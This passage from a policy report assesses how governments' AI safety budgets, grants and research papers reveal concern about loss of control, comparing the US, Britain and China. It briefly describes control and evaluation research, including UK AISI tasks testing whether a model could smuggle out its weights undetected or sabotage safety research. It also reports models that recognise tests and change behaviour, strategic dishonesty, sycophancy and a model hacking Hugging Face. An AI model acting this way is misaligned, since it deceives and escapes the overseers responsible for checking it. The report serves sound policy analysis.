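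For 2018 to 2022, 61% of the papers named a funder. Public or non-profit bodies funded 51% of all the papers, and industry funded 10%. In machine learning, the field closest to much technical safety research, only 36% named a public or non-profit funder and 53% named none.

If those last proportions held for ETO's 11,829 American safety papers, about 4,300 would list a public or non-profit funder and about 6,300 would list no funder. The American government might have funded only a small part of the 4,300, if charities such as Open Philanthropy supported most of them, or it might have funded most of both groups. Gnewuch and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, since a paper that lists no funder may still have had one.

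A missing funding acknowledgement is particularly hard to interpret when the researcher is on a salary. A scientist at a government laboratory may have no grant to mention, and a professor may work on safety during time her university pays for from general public funds. Funders also have different rules about acknowledgements. If one country's agencies require authors to name their grants and another's don't, the first country will seem to fund more research even if both spend the same.

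Acknowledgements don't show how much each funder gave, either. A £50,000 grant and a £5m grant each get a line, and a paper may name six funders without saying which of them funded the safety work. Large grants also tend to produce several papers, which aren't separate signs of government concern.

Even so, acknowledgements allow a fairer comparison than dividing all of a country's safety papers by all of its AI papers. An analyst could calculate what share of the papers naming a particular public agency are about safety. This removes the companies and charities, as well as AI research that the agency had nothing to do with. ETO's *Documentation* for its corpus says that ETO has translated all the names of funding organisations, which would help with Chinese agencies.

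The specific grant behind a paper can be more informative than the name of the funding agency. A paper funded by NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme exists partly because officials decided to pay for safety research, while one on the same subject funded by a general computer science grant may only reflect its author's interests. Analysts can often tell the two apart by looking up the grant number in the paper's acknowledgements.

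They will have to wait for the results, though, because ETO's current table ends in 2024. Most of that programme's papers will have come out later, and researchers may still be working on its grants. If a government became frightened after the AI incidents of 2026 and began funding safety research straight away, the resulting papers might not appear in the counts until near the end of the decade.

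## Separating loss-of-control research from other safety work

A government can spend heavily on AI safety without paying for any research on loss of control. It might fund checks for bias in hiring software, defences against hackers and filters for abusive images, all of which would be useful even if AI systems always stayed under human control. Anyone using grant totals or paper counts as evidence of concern about loss of control therefore has to separate out the research on systems escaping oversight, and the totals depend heavily on which studies are counted.

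Names do not reliably show which work concerns loss of control. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 but still has teams working on loss of control, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

### Sorting projects by the danger they address

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) divides technical safety research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and making society more resilient. Over 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies. Loss-of-control risk assessment is a separate topic within the first area, as it was in the previous edition, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025). This topic covers whether AI systems can evade oversight, acquire money and computing power, or copy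 themselves, and how often they try.

Counting only that topic would miss a lot of relevant work. Casper and Mindermann also list priorities for seven areas of policy, one of which is loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development. The priorities for that area come from six sections of their report and include tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Counting everything under "control" would include too much, because that category also covers filters that check a chatbot's replies for unsafe text.

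The four areas mostly correspond to stages of building and using an AI system. Sorting projects by the danger they address is a better way to judge how concerned a government is about loss of control.

| Category | Which projects belong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to loss of control | Those with little point unless AI systems might resist or escape oversight | Tests for scheming, ways to contain an uncooperative model |
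| Dual-purpose | Those that help with loss of control but also improve products or guard against human misuse | Alignment training, interpretability, tests of hacking ability |
| Other safety work | Those that would matter just as much if AI systems always obeyed | Fairness, image filters, screening of DNA orders |

The first category gives a minimum for loss-of-control research, and the first two together give a maximum. Suppose one state spends $100m on AI safety, with $5m in the first category and $35m in the second, while another spends $50m, with $20m in each of those categories. The first state spends between $5m and $40m on loss-of-control research, and the second spends between $20m and $40m. The second state may well be more concerned about loss of control, even though its total safety spending is half as large.

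Tests of AI systems can fall into either of the first two categories. Casper and Mindermann distinguish a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). A government that feared only human hackers would still want to test a model's hacking ability, but it would have less reason to test whether the model disables its own monitoring without being asked.

Research on narrow systems usually belongs in the third category. Casper and Mindermann think that systems combining autonomy, generality and intelligence are the hardest to control, and that even a self-driving car that drives better than any human would pose a negligible risk of loss of control. By that standard, several projects in the US National Science Foundation's safety programme, including those on autonomous vehicles and electricity systems, would not count as loss-of-control research.

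### Nearly 56,000 conference papers

In 2026, researchers classified all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted for their main programmes since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety (work on frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to that paper.

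| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of papers at the three conferences has risen about 25-fold since 2019. The exact multiple means little, because one more safety paper in 2019 would have cut it to about 22, but the rise since 2023 is based on hundreds of papers. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. This lowers the number of papers but probably affects the share less, since safety makes up a similar proportion of papers at each conference.

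The latest share is about four times ETO's estimate that safety makes up 2% of AI papers. Most of that difference comes from the years covered, since ETO's figures stop in 2024 and safety made up only 1.9% of the conference papers from 2019 to 2024.

Even so, the two figures measure different things. ETO counts work on bias, explainability and ordinary reliability, much of which the conference study put in other classes. ETO's broader definition should give a higher share, but ETO also divides by a much wider range of AI papers, including applied work in fields such as medicine. These differences seem to have roughly cancelled out. If the share were 2% in one country's journals and 8% at these conferences, that would not show that the conference authors were four times as worried.

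The subjects of the 2,328 safety papers matter more here than the total. The table groups those subjects into the three categories. These assignments are judgement calls, because one subject heading can cover quite different papers.

| Category | Subjects and number of papers | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to loss of control | Scheming and deception 34, agent foundations 27, control 9, model organisms 5 | 75 | 3% |
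| Dual-purpose | Interpretability 657, alignment training 457, scalable oversight 164, dangerous-capability evaluations 55, monitoring 53, multi-agent safety 45 | 1,431 | 61% |
| Other safety work | Adversarial robustness 298, red-teaming 286, safeguards 199, policy and governance 26, strategy and forecasting 8, biorisk 3, AI welfare 2 | 822 | 35% |

(Agent foundations is theoretical work on how goal-directed systems reason. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. Scalable oversight means helping people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones.)

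Loss-of-control research therefore makes up between 3% and 65% of these safety papers, depending on how much of the dual-purpose work counts. Reclassifying a small subject such as agent foundations or policy would hardly change this range. How interpretability and alignment training are classified matters more, because together they account for almost half of the papers.

The minimum of 3% probably understates how much specific research exists, because the study left out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. The researchers also warn that the boundary between safety and neighbouring classes is fuzzy. They wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judge this poorly and that even human judgements can conflict. They have published the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check its choices.

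The study groups papers by organisation, not by country, so ranking the United States against China would require further work. The researchers searched the first page and acknowledgements of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. About 600 papers had a confirmed link. Google DeepMind appeared on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

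Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy was credited in the most papers (120), followed by the Long-Term Future Fund (10) and the Future of Life Institute (8). These papers are stronger evidence of concern among private donors than of concern in any government.

Most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from work with no identified link to a listed organisation or funder. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the researchers could retrieve. They estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations, which is too few to explain the fall in the share of linked papers from 56% to 16%. Governments may have paid for much of the other work through ordinary science grants, but other researchers may also have moved into safety because it had become a good way to get papers accepted.

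### Safety research that also sells products

A government that does not fear losing control of AI could still have good reasons to fund the dual-purpose work. Alignment training might stop a future system from resisting its overseers, but it also turns a program that continues text into an assistant that people will pay for. Interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally, might reveal that a model is deceiving its users or help an engineer find why a product keeps making mistakes.

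The same is true of research on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Casper and Mindermann, doubts about reliability and security are a leading obstacle to businesses adopting agents, so progress would help innovation as much as safety.

Dual-purpose research is therefore only weak evidence of concern about loss of control, but it still matters for safety. Suppose a government funds interpretability research to make medical software more reliable, and the results later help researchers detect a deceptive model. The funding will have reduced the risk of losing control, even though the government didn't have that risk in mind.

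Reading project descriptions can identify some of this work as loss-of-control research. When UK AISI introduced its alignment team's agenda, it said the team focuses on AI systems that pursue seriously harmful courses of action on their own and "are not under human control". A classifier might give the same "alignment" label to a project that teaches a chatbot to write shorter summaries, which is much weaker evidence of concern about loss of control.

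### When a better model looks like a safer one

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure how far safety and capability overlap. It examines whether a model's score on common safety tests mostly reflects how capable the model is. The title refers to passing off improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the test results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that differed most between models. For 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical, and −100% that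 they were exactly reversed. On every safety test, a higher score meant a safer model.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in oversight experiments) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer (used to test alignment) | 78.7% |
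| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety tests in the table were at least as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests were. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for around half of the safety tests they studied. A company could improve its scores on these tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

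The negative results matter more for loss of control. More capable models were more sycophantic and did worse on MACHIAVELLI, which includes measures of power-seeking. Improving capability alone was not going to fix these tendencies, so a government that funded research on them was supporting work that normal product development might not include. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that every test of a model's tendencies will show the same pattern, because intuition did not reliably predict which test scores correlated with capability.

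Their explanations for safetywashing are also relevant to government budgets. Companies want to look responsible, and people tend to treat anything by a well-known safety team as safety research. Researchers who need money have a reason to describe capability work as safety work in grant applications. If a government spent $20m on a safety programme and half went to relabelled capability work, its budget would show $20m for safety, but only $10m would pay for research that made AI safer relative to its capabilities. The officials might still have been sincere, since they could have missed the relabelling.

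The correlations do not prove that alignment research is useless, because they compare different models, whereas researchers often test a technique by applying it to a single model and looking for an improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score, which measures how well a model judges its own certainty, may work properly in tests on a single model even though it tracks accuracy almost perfectly across models. They respond that once a test becomes popular, people tend to ignore rules that limit it to this use.

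A similar objection concerns scalable oversight. Researchers in that field use hard question-answering tests such as QuALITY to see whether a person with limited information can get a reliable answer from a more knowledgeable system, not to improve the model's own score. Ren and colleagues reply that many of the methods still end up as ways to raise such scores.

Supporters of alignment research also argue that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. If so, a model could do well on every current alignment test and still become dangerous later. Ren and colleagues respond that, in that case, current tests fail to measure the problem that matters. Their response criticises the tests but leaves open whether governments should fund research on the problem. They also did not study transparency research, which includes interpretability, so their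 results provide no direct evidence about the largest subject in the conference count.

The percentages are out of date because they come from older models such as Llama-3 70B. Later evidence partly supports the distinction between what models know and how they behave. Casper and Mindermann report that leading models now make fewer false statements by mistake, but that researchers have documented cases of strategic dishonesty. In their section on highly capable systems, they repeat the warning about safetywashing and point out that methods for overseeing such systems could help developers build AI that people can't reliably monitor.

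Safety scores have also become harder to trust because some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, noticed this so often in a Claude 4.6 model that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Research on this problem fits the category of loss-of-control research better than most work on alignment scores does, because it deals with a system that may mislead the people checking it.

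### How much of Britain's institute works on loss of control?

The British institute published its research priorities in *Our Research Agenda*, which the industry body techUK (2025) summarised that May. The agenda describes 11 areas of work but gives no budget or staff numbers for any of them.

| Category | Areas in the agenda | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to loss of control | Autonomous systems, control, alignment | 3 |
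| Dual-purpose | Human influence, science of evaluations, capabilities post-training, cyber misuse | 4 |
| Other safety work | Dual-use science, criminal misuse, societal resilience, safeguards | 4 |

The work in the first row is clearly about systems escaping oversight. According to UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the autonomous systems team has built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, while doing a legitimate job and avoiding detection. The control team builds replicas of AI companies' computer systems and tests whether its safeguards would catch a model that tried to leak secrets or sabotage safety research. UK AISI says its control and alignment teams work to counter loss of control, while its safeguards team works to counter misuse.

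The dual-purpose areas are harder to classify. The human influence team studies how AI might manipulate people for commercial or political ends, but UK AISI also calls manipulation a critical link in the chain of events leading to loss of control. Capabilities post-training tries to get a model to show the most it can do, which matters whether the danger is a hacker or the model itself. Cyber misuse research is mainly about human attackers, but its tests measure skills that an escaping system would need.

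If every area cost the same, the first row would account for 27% of the institute's £66m budget for 2025/26, and the first two rows for 64%. Spending on loss of control would then be between £18m and £42m.

These estimates assume, for convenience, that every area costs the same. If each area in the first row cost half as much as each of the others, the minimum share would fall to 16%, or about £10m. If each cost twice as much as each of the others, the maximum would rise to 71%, or about £47m. The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its research because some of it is sensitive, and it gives no details of its work on dual-use science. A large secret programme on biological weapons would lower the true share.

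The answer also depends on which list an analyst uses. UK AISI's website gives seven examples of its research areas, and three of them (43%) are autonomy, control and alignment. That is well above the 27% from the agenda, but only because the website leaves out some of the other areas. The range also excludes outside grants from The Alignment Project, since much of that money came from other funders.

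The minimum of 27% of research areas is far above the 3% of conference safety papers that were specific to loss of control, but the size of the gap means little because research areas and papers are different units. The institute's research areas are better evidence of what worries the British government, because a government institute chooses its own subjects, while conference papers reflect what thousands of researchers wanted to study and could get accepted.

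Ministers have described the institute's work in similar terms. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in January 2026, Narayan (2026) named two examples of the risks the institute focuses on: AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over autonomous systems. In another answer that March, Narayan said the institute was studying abilities that could help AI evade human control and how prone models are to acting against their developers' intentions.

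The agenda is also out of date. In early 2026 the institute was recruiting for a new team to study how people could lose the ability to oversee, correct or shut down AI systems. The job advertisement, UK AISI's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, says models of such risks are far less developed than those for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Adding the team as a twelfth area would raise the minimum from 27% to 33%, but the institute's spending on loss of control might not have changed if it moved the new staff from its control or alignment teams.

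## Safety as a share of AI investment

A government that spends $10m on AI safety and $100m on AI as a whole has different priorities from one that spends $10m on safety and $100bn on AI. Dividing a country's safety spending by its AI investment is meant to show this difference, but analysts can define AI investment in many ways. Plausible totals for the United States range from less than $1bn to almost $300bn a year, and the choice of total usually affects the ratio more than the size of the safety budget does.

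### The American share

The simplest numerator for this share is the budget of America's safety institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre received $10m in the 2026 financial year and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress has not settled the centre's funding for 2027. The current stopgap funding expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

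Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, puts US federal spending on AI-related grants and contracts at $20.4bn for 2013 to 2024, or about $1.7bn a year. This total includes agreements that fall outside the usual purchasing rules. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at $285.9bn in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) describes Stargate, a joint venture that plans to invest between $100bn and $500bn in data centres by 2029. The table uses the higher sum, spread evenly over five years, and the government's own figures for federal AI research.

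| Denominator | Yearly amount | $10m as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI contracts without grants, 2024 | $0.81bn | 1.2% |
| Public AI contracts and grants, average for 2013–2024 | $1.7bn | 0.6% |
| Federal AI research, 2025 estimate | $4.2bn | 0.24% |
| Public AI contracts and grants, 2024 | $5.9bn | 0.17% |
| Stargate data centres | $100bn | 0.01% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | 0.0035% |

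The first share is about 350 times the last, with the same $10m in both.

The 0.6% figure is misleading because public spending on AI grew from under $0.1bn in 2013 to $5.9bn in 2024, so average annual spending over those years is well below what the government spends now. The 0.17% figure describes recent priorities more fairly.

Even safety's share of federal AI grant money depends on decisions that have little to do with safety. The health department and the National Science Foundation each gave out about 40% of that money in 2024. If the health department put another $1bn into using AI to study cancer, safety's share would fall from 0.17% to about 0.15% without any change in officials' concern about losing control of AI.

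The government's plans could sharply reduce the centre's share of federal spending on AI research. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out commitments to a programme that uses AI in scientific research. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the pledge came as overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027. If the $5bn were all new money for a single year, federal spending on AI research would rise from $4.2bn to $9.2bn, and the centre's $10m would fall from 0.24% of it to 0.11%.

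The administration has also asked Congress for $46bn for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Adding that to the $4.2bn would cut the safety centre's share to 0.02%. Unlike a boom in private investment, this increase would be the government's own choice, so raising its AI spending twelvefold while keeping the safety centre at $10m would be some evidence of its priorities.

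### Which $10m?

The numerator is also uncertain, though much less so. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement accompanying the 2026 budget gave at least $55m for AI research and measurement at NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, and up to $10m for work through the centre. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants more funding for the centre, puts the centre's operating budget at $15m.

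Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says Britain's institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. Transformer probably also used the higher figure of $15m for CAISI, since Britain's £66m for 2025/26 (about $88m) is almost six times $15m but nearly nine times $10m.

$15m is 0.26% of the $5.9bn in public contracts and grants, and $55m is 0.9%. The centre's work also covers much more than loss of control. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) says its evaluations of national security risks will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign AI systems and the state of international competition.

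Congress may raise the budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20m a year. FedScoop reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing the centre would need closer to $100m. He had proposed that sum as an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. $100m would be 1.7% of public contracts and grants.

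Obernolte's reason is better evidence of concern about loss of control than the size of the budget is. He argued that OpenAI's "loss of control" of a model that hacked Hugging Face made the centre's mission more urgent. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed at the same hearing that the centre could use more resources, but his reason was the difficulty of recruiting experts who could earn more in industry.

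### Britain, Germany and China

Britain's share is far higher than that of the United States. Its institute's $88m equals about 19% of the $454.4m in AI contracts that British public bodies awarded in 2024, compared with 1.2% for the American centre.

That gap is too wide to take literally. Stanford HAI presents its European and American figures separately because many European contracts record the most a public body might spend, not what it spent. The European data also leave out grants, which make up most of the American total. An institute's budget includes salaries, which are not contracts, so it is not simply a part of the contract total it is divided by. The institute's budget would be 67% of Britain's average yearly contracts since 2013 (about $132m). A country with few contracts and a large institute could easily have a share over 100%.

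The 2025 Spending Review gives a cleaner British figure because the safety money is part of the total and the same government set both amounts. The review allotted £2bn to the government's AI plan, including £240m for the institute, so safety testing got 12% of the plan.

Britain would also lead if safety spending were measured as a share of private AI investment, whatever the British total is. Its $88m would be as small a share as America's 0.0035% only if Britain had $2.5tn of private AI investment in a year, which is over 60% of its GDP.

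Germany's public AI contracts came to $206.6m in 2024. A German testing body with a budget of $5m would have half as much money as the American centre, but its budget would equal 2.4% of the country's public AI contracts, twice the American share.

China has no published budget to compare with the American centre's. If we assume it also spends $10m, the ranking depends only on the AI investment figure used as the denominator. China's private AI investment was $12.4bn in 2025, but Quartz notes the AI Index's warning that this figure significantly understates total Chinese spending. State investment funds have put about $184bn into Chinese AI companies since 2000, according to the AI Index estimate in Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*. That averages about $7.4bn a year.

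| Denominator | United States | China, if it also spends $10m |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | 0.0035% | 0.08% |
| Average yearly state money | 0.6% | 0.14% |

China appears 23 times as committed to safety as the United States in the first row, but less than a quarter as committed in the second. The second row is a rough comparison because state funds that buy stakes in companies differ from research grants. Using America's $5.9bn for 2024 instead of its average would reduce its share to 0.17%, only just above China's. But Chinese funds have probably also invested more in recent years than in the early 2000s, so using recent figures would lower China's share too.

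### Does private investment belong in the measure?

There is a reasonable case for including private investment, because private companies are building the systems that might escape control and governments let them. A government can tax AI companies, license them or forbid some of what they do, so the amount they invest depends partly on its policy. The American government has also encouraged them. Stanford HAI's account of 2025 includes an executive order to speed up data-centre construction by leasing federal land to private companies, and Stargate's founders announced the venture at the White House.

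Including private investment also helps show whether public spending on AI safety is adequate, which public budgets alone can't. If companies spend $285.9bn on building AI and the state spends $10m on checking it, the checking may well be inadequate, even though the state didn't decide how much companies spend.

The case against this measure is that governments do not choose the level of AI investment, which depends mostly on how much profit investors expect. According to Stanford HAI's *Economy*, private AI investment worldwide grew by 127.5% in 2025. In a country where it grew at that rate, safety's share would have fallen by 56% if the government had kept its safety budget flat. The government would have had to more than double the budget to keep the share constant. If AI stocks crashed and investment fell, the share would rise, and the government would look more worried even if it spent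 no more on safety.

A worried government also has no good reason to keep the share constant. In the spending model used earlier, doubling the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2% raised the best safety budget only from $2.3bn to $3bn. So even if doubling AI investment doubled the danger, a government acting on its fear would let safety's share fall.

The second argument is stronger for judging what a government believes. Comparing safety spending with private investment helps show whether safety work is keeping up with AI, but a measure of the government's concern should compare it only with what the government itself spent on AI or gave up in revenue to encourage it. If a government granted tax relief worth 10% of $100bn in AI investment, it would have given up $10bn, and $10m for safety would be 0.1% of that. A government's laws are a clearer guide than this ratio to what it permits.

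This rule is harder to apply in China, where the line between state and private money is less clear. On the figures above, leaving out private investment removes about 98% of the American total but about 63% of the Chinese one. An analyst who used the rule to compare the two countries would need to find out which Chinese investments the state had directed.

### Safety spending by companies and charities

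A ratio that counts private investment in AI should also count private spending on safety. Otherwise it compares one small government office with an entire industry. If American companies put 1% of that $285.9bn into safety, they would be spending $2.9bn, nearly 300 times the centre's budget, and safety's share would be about 1%, not 0.0035%.

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their AI investment goes to safety. Companies don't have to report safety research separately in their accounts, and they say little about its results. According to Stanford HAI's report, almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on capability tests, but reporting on tests of responsible AI is "spotty".

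The best public estimate of AI safety spending is McAleese's count of a little over $100m in grants for 2024, which mostly covers charitable funding. That is ten times the American centre's budget, but only about 0.035% of American private AI investment in 2025.

An analyst could estimate company spending by multiplying the number of safety researchers by the cost of each, including computing power. As a hypothetical example, 500 researchers at $1m each would bring the total to $500m, while 1,000 at $2m each would bring it to $2bn. The actual number of safety researchers is hard to determine because it depends on whether an engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions counts as one. Computing costs are even harder to determine, because a company might use the same chips for safety research and product development.

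Most of this money is little evidence of government concern, because a company's spending reflects such concern only if a law made it spend more. California passed such a law in 2025, requiring large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. The cost of complying with it is evidence of concern in California but not in the federal government, since President Trump signed an executive order that December to curb state AI laws.

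### Proposals for a fixed share

Some scientists have proposed a minimum share of AI funding for safety. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, including two other Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate, urged companies and governments to put at least a third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, 2023).

A week later, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS 2023) called on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, among the signatories. Another Chinese participant, Ya-Qin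 Zhang, said it was "crucial" for governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

The Chinese signatures show that some leading scientists in both countries support a large minimum share for safety, but they are not evidence that either government does.

A government could meet the first proposal partly by funding research on bias in hiring software, which counts as ethical use. The second relates more closely to loss of control, but a government could still spend the whole amount on other kinds of safety and governance.

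A third of the federal government's $4.2bn for AI research would be $1.4bn, or 140 times the centre's budget. If almost none of the $4.2bn now goes to safety, the government could reach a third by moving $1.4bn from other AI research. To reach a third without cutting that research, it would need to add $2.1bn for safety, half the existing $4.2bn.

The money might be hard to spend well. Britain's Alignment Project received roughly 800 first-round applications. Funding all of them at £450,000 each, about the average for those it chose, would cost roughly $480m. That is a third of what the American government alone would have to spend each year, and it would mean funding even the weakest proposals.

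No government appears to have adopted a one-third rule or any other minimum share for safety. Safety's 12% share of Britain's AI plan is the highest of the comparable figures here, but it resulted from ordinary budget decisions, and funding a new supercomputer could halve it. The American bill would set a dollar amount that would not rise with AI spending.

In a later version of their paper, Bengio and his co-authors instead compared the American institute's $10m a year with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7bn (University of Oxford, 2024). This avoids having to define AI investment, because it compares what one government spends on two kinds of danger. But the FDA is a regulator with legal powers over food and medicines that people already use, so even a government very worried about AI would not necessarily give a testing centre a similar budget.

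Rival governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree to spend the same fraction of their AI investment on safety, and each could then check the other's budget. The weak point is again the denominator, total AI spending. If a state declared $3bn of AI research, spent $1bn of it on safety and hid another $3bn in its military budget, its published share would be a third and its real share a sixth. Officials with a quota to fill would also have a strong incentive to relabel other work as safety research.

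## China's safety effort, where budgets are not itemised

The Chinese government doesn't publish what it spends on AI safety, so the comparison of shares in the previous section used an assumed figure. Outside analysts can still partly assess the country's safety effort from the institutions that do safety work, state funders' calls for proposals, Chinese researchers' papers, and what is known about private donations. The first difficulty is working out what Chinese officials mean by safety.

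### What *anquan* covers

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for deliberate harm, but in Chinese, food safety, workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security are all *anquan*. A programme on AI *anquan* could therefore cover models that escape human control, hackers who steal models, or chatbots that criticise the Communist Party.

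Some translators use both "safety" and "security" for the same Chinese term. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, gives the title of a 2025 report as "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report". The report comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large think tank under the industry ministry. Other translators pick one word, so the results of searching English translations for "AI safety" depend partly on the translators' habits.

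The official meaning of *anquan* (safety or security) includes control over what people read and say. China's most detailed statement on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and expanded a year later. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content, which appears in the second version alongside newer concerns. Filtering a chatbot's answers about Chinese politics counts as *anquan* work under such a framework.

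The people who write China's AI standards come from a similar mix of fields. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, one of the country's main standards bodies. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, his vice-chairs come from CAICT, from the national cyber emergency response centre, from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and from a state centre that evaluates IT security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for 2026 include safety standards for AI agents, but they also cover personal data and chatbots that imitate people.

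Suppose a Chinese laboratory spends RMB 100m on *anquan*, with RMB 60m going to political filtering, RMB 30m to cybersecurity and RMB 10m to testing whether models evade oversight. In this invented example, the total for "safety" is ten times the amount spent on loss of control. A Western institute has no political filtering to pay for, so comparing the two totals would overstate the Chinese laboratory's relative spending on loss of control.

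Some of the filtering work may still help prevent loss of control. Training a chatbot to refuse banned political subjects is much like training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and both depend on reliably controlling what a model does. A government that cared only about censorship would have a good reason to fund research on making models obey.

### Institutions without a published budget

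China's nearest equivalent to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to establish what it does. The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety and describes a research network rather than an association.

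CnAISDA is more accurately described as a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development is a more surprising member because it has little connection with AI. It coordinates over twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide support services or be there to represent development interests.

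The network mainly represents China in international discussions of AI, and it also advises the government. It doesn't appear to test models itself, but several of its members do. Their tests range from whether a model's output would harm China's national image to whether a model could help somebody make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this testing is sometimes unclear.

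CnAISDA has no budget or staff of its own, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It relies on people its members already employ, and its phone number and address are at Tsinghua. As with the Japanese and French institutes, the lack of a separate budget doesn't mean that its work costs nothing.

Founding the network cost the state very little, so its existence is weak evidence of official fear. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind it, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

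Shanghai AI Lab is a better place to look for actual research. It has a programme on safe and trustworthy AI, and in 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an. But the lab also develops the InternLM family of models, and ChinaTalk points out that safety isn't the main focus of any of the large state-backed bodies. Counting the lab's whole budget as safety spending would include the cost of making models more capable. The share of staff and computing power that the safety programme gets would be the useful figure, but it isn't public.

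### What the grant guides ask for

Chinese funding agencies publish guides listing what they will fund. These guides are better evidence of official priorities than papers are, because officials choose the subjects before anyone applies.

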